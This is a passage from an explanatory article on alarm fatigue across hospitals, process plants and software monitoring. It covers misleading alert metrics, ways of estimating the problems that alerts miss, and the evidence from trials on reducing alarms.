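Drew and colleagues judged only alarms that had gone off, so they couldn't tell how many dangerous rhythms the monitors had missed. A monitor with a persistently noisy signal stops checking for abnormal rhythms. It sounds a warning when it does this, but a hospital that counted only rhythm alarms would see fewer of them and count that as an improvement.

### Four measures that can mislead

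A team can get four of the measures in this table from its alert log. The fifth, the number of problems that produced no alert, is the most important but takes more work to find.

| Measure | How it can improve while safety gets worse |
|---|---|
| Alerts per person per shift | Someone silences real alerts, or a sensor fails |
| Share of alerts acted on | A stricter threshold removes real alerts along with false ones |
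| Time to acknowledge | People acknowledge alerts without looking at them |
| Share from the ten noisiest sources | Other sources get noisier, or the team mutes a source with a real fault |
| Real problems that produced no alert | The team stops looking for them |

The number of alerts per person should include only new alerts that the person received, since the log may also contain alerts that the system filtered out. VanCamp warns that suppressing an alarm that has been on for days improves the figures without fixing the fault. The IChemE Safety Centre measures calm and disturbed periods separately, because operators hardly need alarms when the plant is stable. A plant that removes 50 trivial alarms a day from quiet shifts may be no better prepared for an emergency.

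The share of alerts that people act on can rise because a team has discarded too many alerts, as with the machine monitor's strictest threshold, which removed most of the false alerts but missed more faults. A hard stop can also raise the share because it leaves people no way to refuse.

Time to acknowledge is especially easy to misread. OE Digital reports that several hundred alarms commonly arrive in the first ten minutes after an upset on an offshore installation. Operators who acknowledge them unread could record their fastest times while losing track of the plant's condition. The time until someone takes a useful action is a better measure, though a person usually has to read the records to determine when that happened.

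The share of alerts that comes from the ten noisiest sources can fall even if no alerts are eliminated. If ten sources produce 400 of 1,000 alerts, their share is 40%. If the other sources then produce 1,000 more, that share drops to 20%, even though the supervisor now has twice as many alerts.

The published target for the top ten sources' share of alarms, from under 1% to about 5%, is also odd. Ten sources can produce less than 1% of the alarms only if more than 1,000 different sources go off. At a quiet plant where only 60 sources go off, the top ten must produce at least a sixth of the alarms. The top-ten list is useful for deciding what to repair, but the percentage isn't a good score.

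### Estimating what the alerts miss

A missed problem leaves no entry in the alert log, so a team has to find it through other sources, such as customer complaints, inspections, patient records or near-miss reports. Sloss wants a written review of every significant incident, and considers reviews of incidents that paged nobody even more valuable because they probably reveal gaps in the monitoring. Guy recommends also checking whether the system suppressed an alarm that could have prevented the incident.

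Each review should establish where the warning failed. The system may not have detected the problem, a filter may have removed the alert, or the alert may have arrived but not helped the person who received it. Replacing a sensor fixes only a failure to detect the problem.

Past incidents can also give a rough estimate of the problems nobody has found. Suppose that in one year, alerts revealed 40 real problems. Customers and inspectors, working independently, found 20, and 15 of those had also set off an alert. (The figures are illustrative.) Then:

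estimated number of problems = found by alerts × found independently ÷ found by both

This gives 40 × 20 ÷ 15, or about 53 problems. The alerts caught 75% of them and missed about 13. Customers and inspectors found five of those 13, so about eight are still undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second.

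With only 20 independent finds, the true share caught by alerts could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The estimate is also probably too high, because large failures are more likely than small ones both to set off an alert and to annoy a customer.

Planted test events, like the imitation attacks for security filters and the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study, give the team more control. The team can feed a false reading into a test copy of a pump's sensor, then record whether an alert reaches the right person and whether she responds correctly. Google runs an annual disaster exercise that tests its systems and services over several days.

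A small test can't establish that misses are rare. If 30 planted events all reach someone who handles them correctly, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Planted events also add to the load, and Bainbridge's warning about staged failures applies if people start to assume that a strange alert is only a test. Most teams probably need only a few planted events a month, disclosed afterwards, and can pool the results over a year.

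Before making a change, a team can also test it on old data. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests working out how the past month or year of alarms would have looked with the proposed changes in place, which shows how many alarms would disappear. The team should then check that, for every real incident in that period, the alarm that mattered would still have sounded. Old data can't show how operators would have behaved with fewer alarms.

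### Fewer alerts

Fewer alerts do not necessarily mean that people respond better or that anyone is safer. A 19-second delay removes alarms shorter than 19 seconds by definition, so no trial is needed to show that. It is less clear whether hospitals can get busy staff to change settings and keep doing it.

Paine, Goel and colleagues, in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016), searched 4,629 titles and found 32 relevant studies of hospital monitors. The share of actionable alarms ranged from under 1% to 36%. A 2026 review of intensive care, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reports similar results from earlier studies, which estimated that about 72% to 99% of alarms were nonactionable or irrelevant.

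Only eight of the 32 studies tested a way to reduce alarms, and most of those made several changes at once. Paine and colleagues considered wider alarm limits, short delays and fresh electrodes promising but unproven.

Individual hospitals have reported large reductions in alarms. One newborn intensive care unit used new limits, delays and a more sensitive probe to cut a type of oxygen alarm that ends without intervention by 64% (*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*). At another hospital, a 56-bed intensive care unit had fewer alarms in the two months after it got software that helps nurses set limits for each patient than in the two months before (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018, *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*). The research team included staff of Philips, which makes the software.

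Before-and-after comparisons are risky because a few patients can produce a large share of the alarms. In the San Francisco data, discharging one patient would have removed almost half of the alarms that the nurse scientists judged, so any change made that week would have seemed very effective.

A trial published in 2018 by Bonafide and colleagues avoided much of this problem. They randomly assigned eight units of a children's hospital either to carry on as usual or to add alarms to their daily safety huddle, a short staff meeting. There, staff reviewed data on the patients with the most alarms and discussed how to reduce those alarms. The huddle units ended up with two fewer alarms per patient per day than the other units, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

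Alarms did fall for the patients whom staff discussed, who had 97 fewer a day than patients they hadn't discussed. This part of the study wasn't randomised, and patients with unusually many alarms tend to have fewer later anyway. But the result suggests that the method may work and that the units used it too little. Staff discussed fewer than one patient per unit per day, too few to affect a whole ward.

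### Faster or better responses

There is little evidence that reducing alerts helps people respond, although it should. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues reviewed earlier control-room tests and were unimpressed. In a 1989 test, a new display cut alarms by 80%, yet operators took longer to bring the situation under control and made more control actions. Another test found no benefit from using logical rules to suppress alarms.

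Stanton and colleagues think suppressing alarms deprived operators of information they then had to search for. That fits the Energy Institute's warning about operators who recognise a fault from its pattern of alarms. However, the 1989 display also introduced colour codes, so having fewer alarms may not have caused the delay.

Stanton and colleagues then tested whether the number of irrelevant alarms matters or only how fast alarms arrive. They had 45 people sort messages into targets and non-targets while also comparing rotated shapes. Between 2% and 10% of the messages were targets, and a message arrived every one, four or eight seconds. People detected targets less well at one message a second than at the slower rates, but the share of targets made no significant difference.

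The experiment had only five people in each of nine groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants also had to answer every message, so they could not learn to ignore them. The experiment therefore tested overload, but it was a poor test of whether people stop believing an alarm that has often been wrong.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), a study of 396,011 real alarms from three Swedish hospitals, also found little effect from load. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones. An extra 128 alarms an hour was associated with a one-second delay in confirming high-severity alarms. For low-severity alarms, only about five extra alarms an hour were associated with the same delay.

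This result looks very different from the one at the American children's hospital, where intensive-care nurses took minutes longer to respond after many useless alarms. The Swedish study measured how long staff took to confirm an alarm, while the American one measured how long a nurse took to come and look. Someone near a monitor can press a button in 11 seconds without thinking about the patient. But the Swedish result at least suggests that staff in a noisy department still put severe alarms first.

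None of these studies randomly reduced real alarms and then measured how well people responded. The closest other evidence comes from the Boston hospital, where doctors accepted only slightly more of the severe drug warnings after the hospital hid the mildest ones. Large reductions seem likely to help people who are badly overloaded, as in the pipeline experiments. For everyone else, fewer alerts may not be enough unless the remaining ones are also more useful.

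### Less harm

Individual cases show that ignored alarms can lead to deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose death at a prestigious American medical centre made news in 2010. The monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death. A single case can't show how many deaths would be prevented by reducing the number of alarms.

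In a trial published in 2021, Wilson and colleagues tested how adding an alert affects patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 6,030 patients with sudden kidney injury at six American hospitals to two groups. For half of the patients, a pop-up told the doctor about the injury and suggested a set of orders, while doctors of the other half got no pop-up. The alert made no detectable difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients in the alert group had worse kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of the others.

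At two of the hospitals, which weren't teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those without an alert. The researchers found some changes in treatment, but these didn't seem to explain the deaths. The two hospitals had only 765 of the patients, and some hospitals will differ by chance when looked at separately, so the result doesn't show that the pop-up caused the deaths. It is still worrying enough that designers shouldn't assume an accurate alert is harmless, and it is a good reason to test important alerts before hospitals adopt them.

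Reports that a reduction caused no harm need similar caution. The newborn unit reported that it cut its oxygen alarms without harming patients, which is reassuring about common problems but less so about rare ones. If a unit makes a change and then treats 500 patients without a disaster, the true rate of disasters could still be as high as six per 1,000.

Finding a benefit is just as hard. Suppose, for illustration, that one patient in 1,000 suffers a serious injury because staff missed an alarm, and that better alarms would halve the number. A trial would need about 94,000 patients, half in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need more if it randomised whole wards instead of individual patients. The kidney trial, which was large for this field, had 6,030 patients.

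The same calculation shows that a trial measuring refinery explosions would be impractical. If a plant had a one-in-1,000 chance of a major explosion each year and better alarms halved that chance, researchers would need 47,000 plant-years in each group to detect the difference. With 100 plants per group, the trial would take 470 years. Ten years without an explosion therefore doesn't prove that a plant's new alarm system works. The plant can instead introduce test faults every month and count how many the operators catch.
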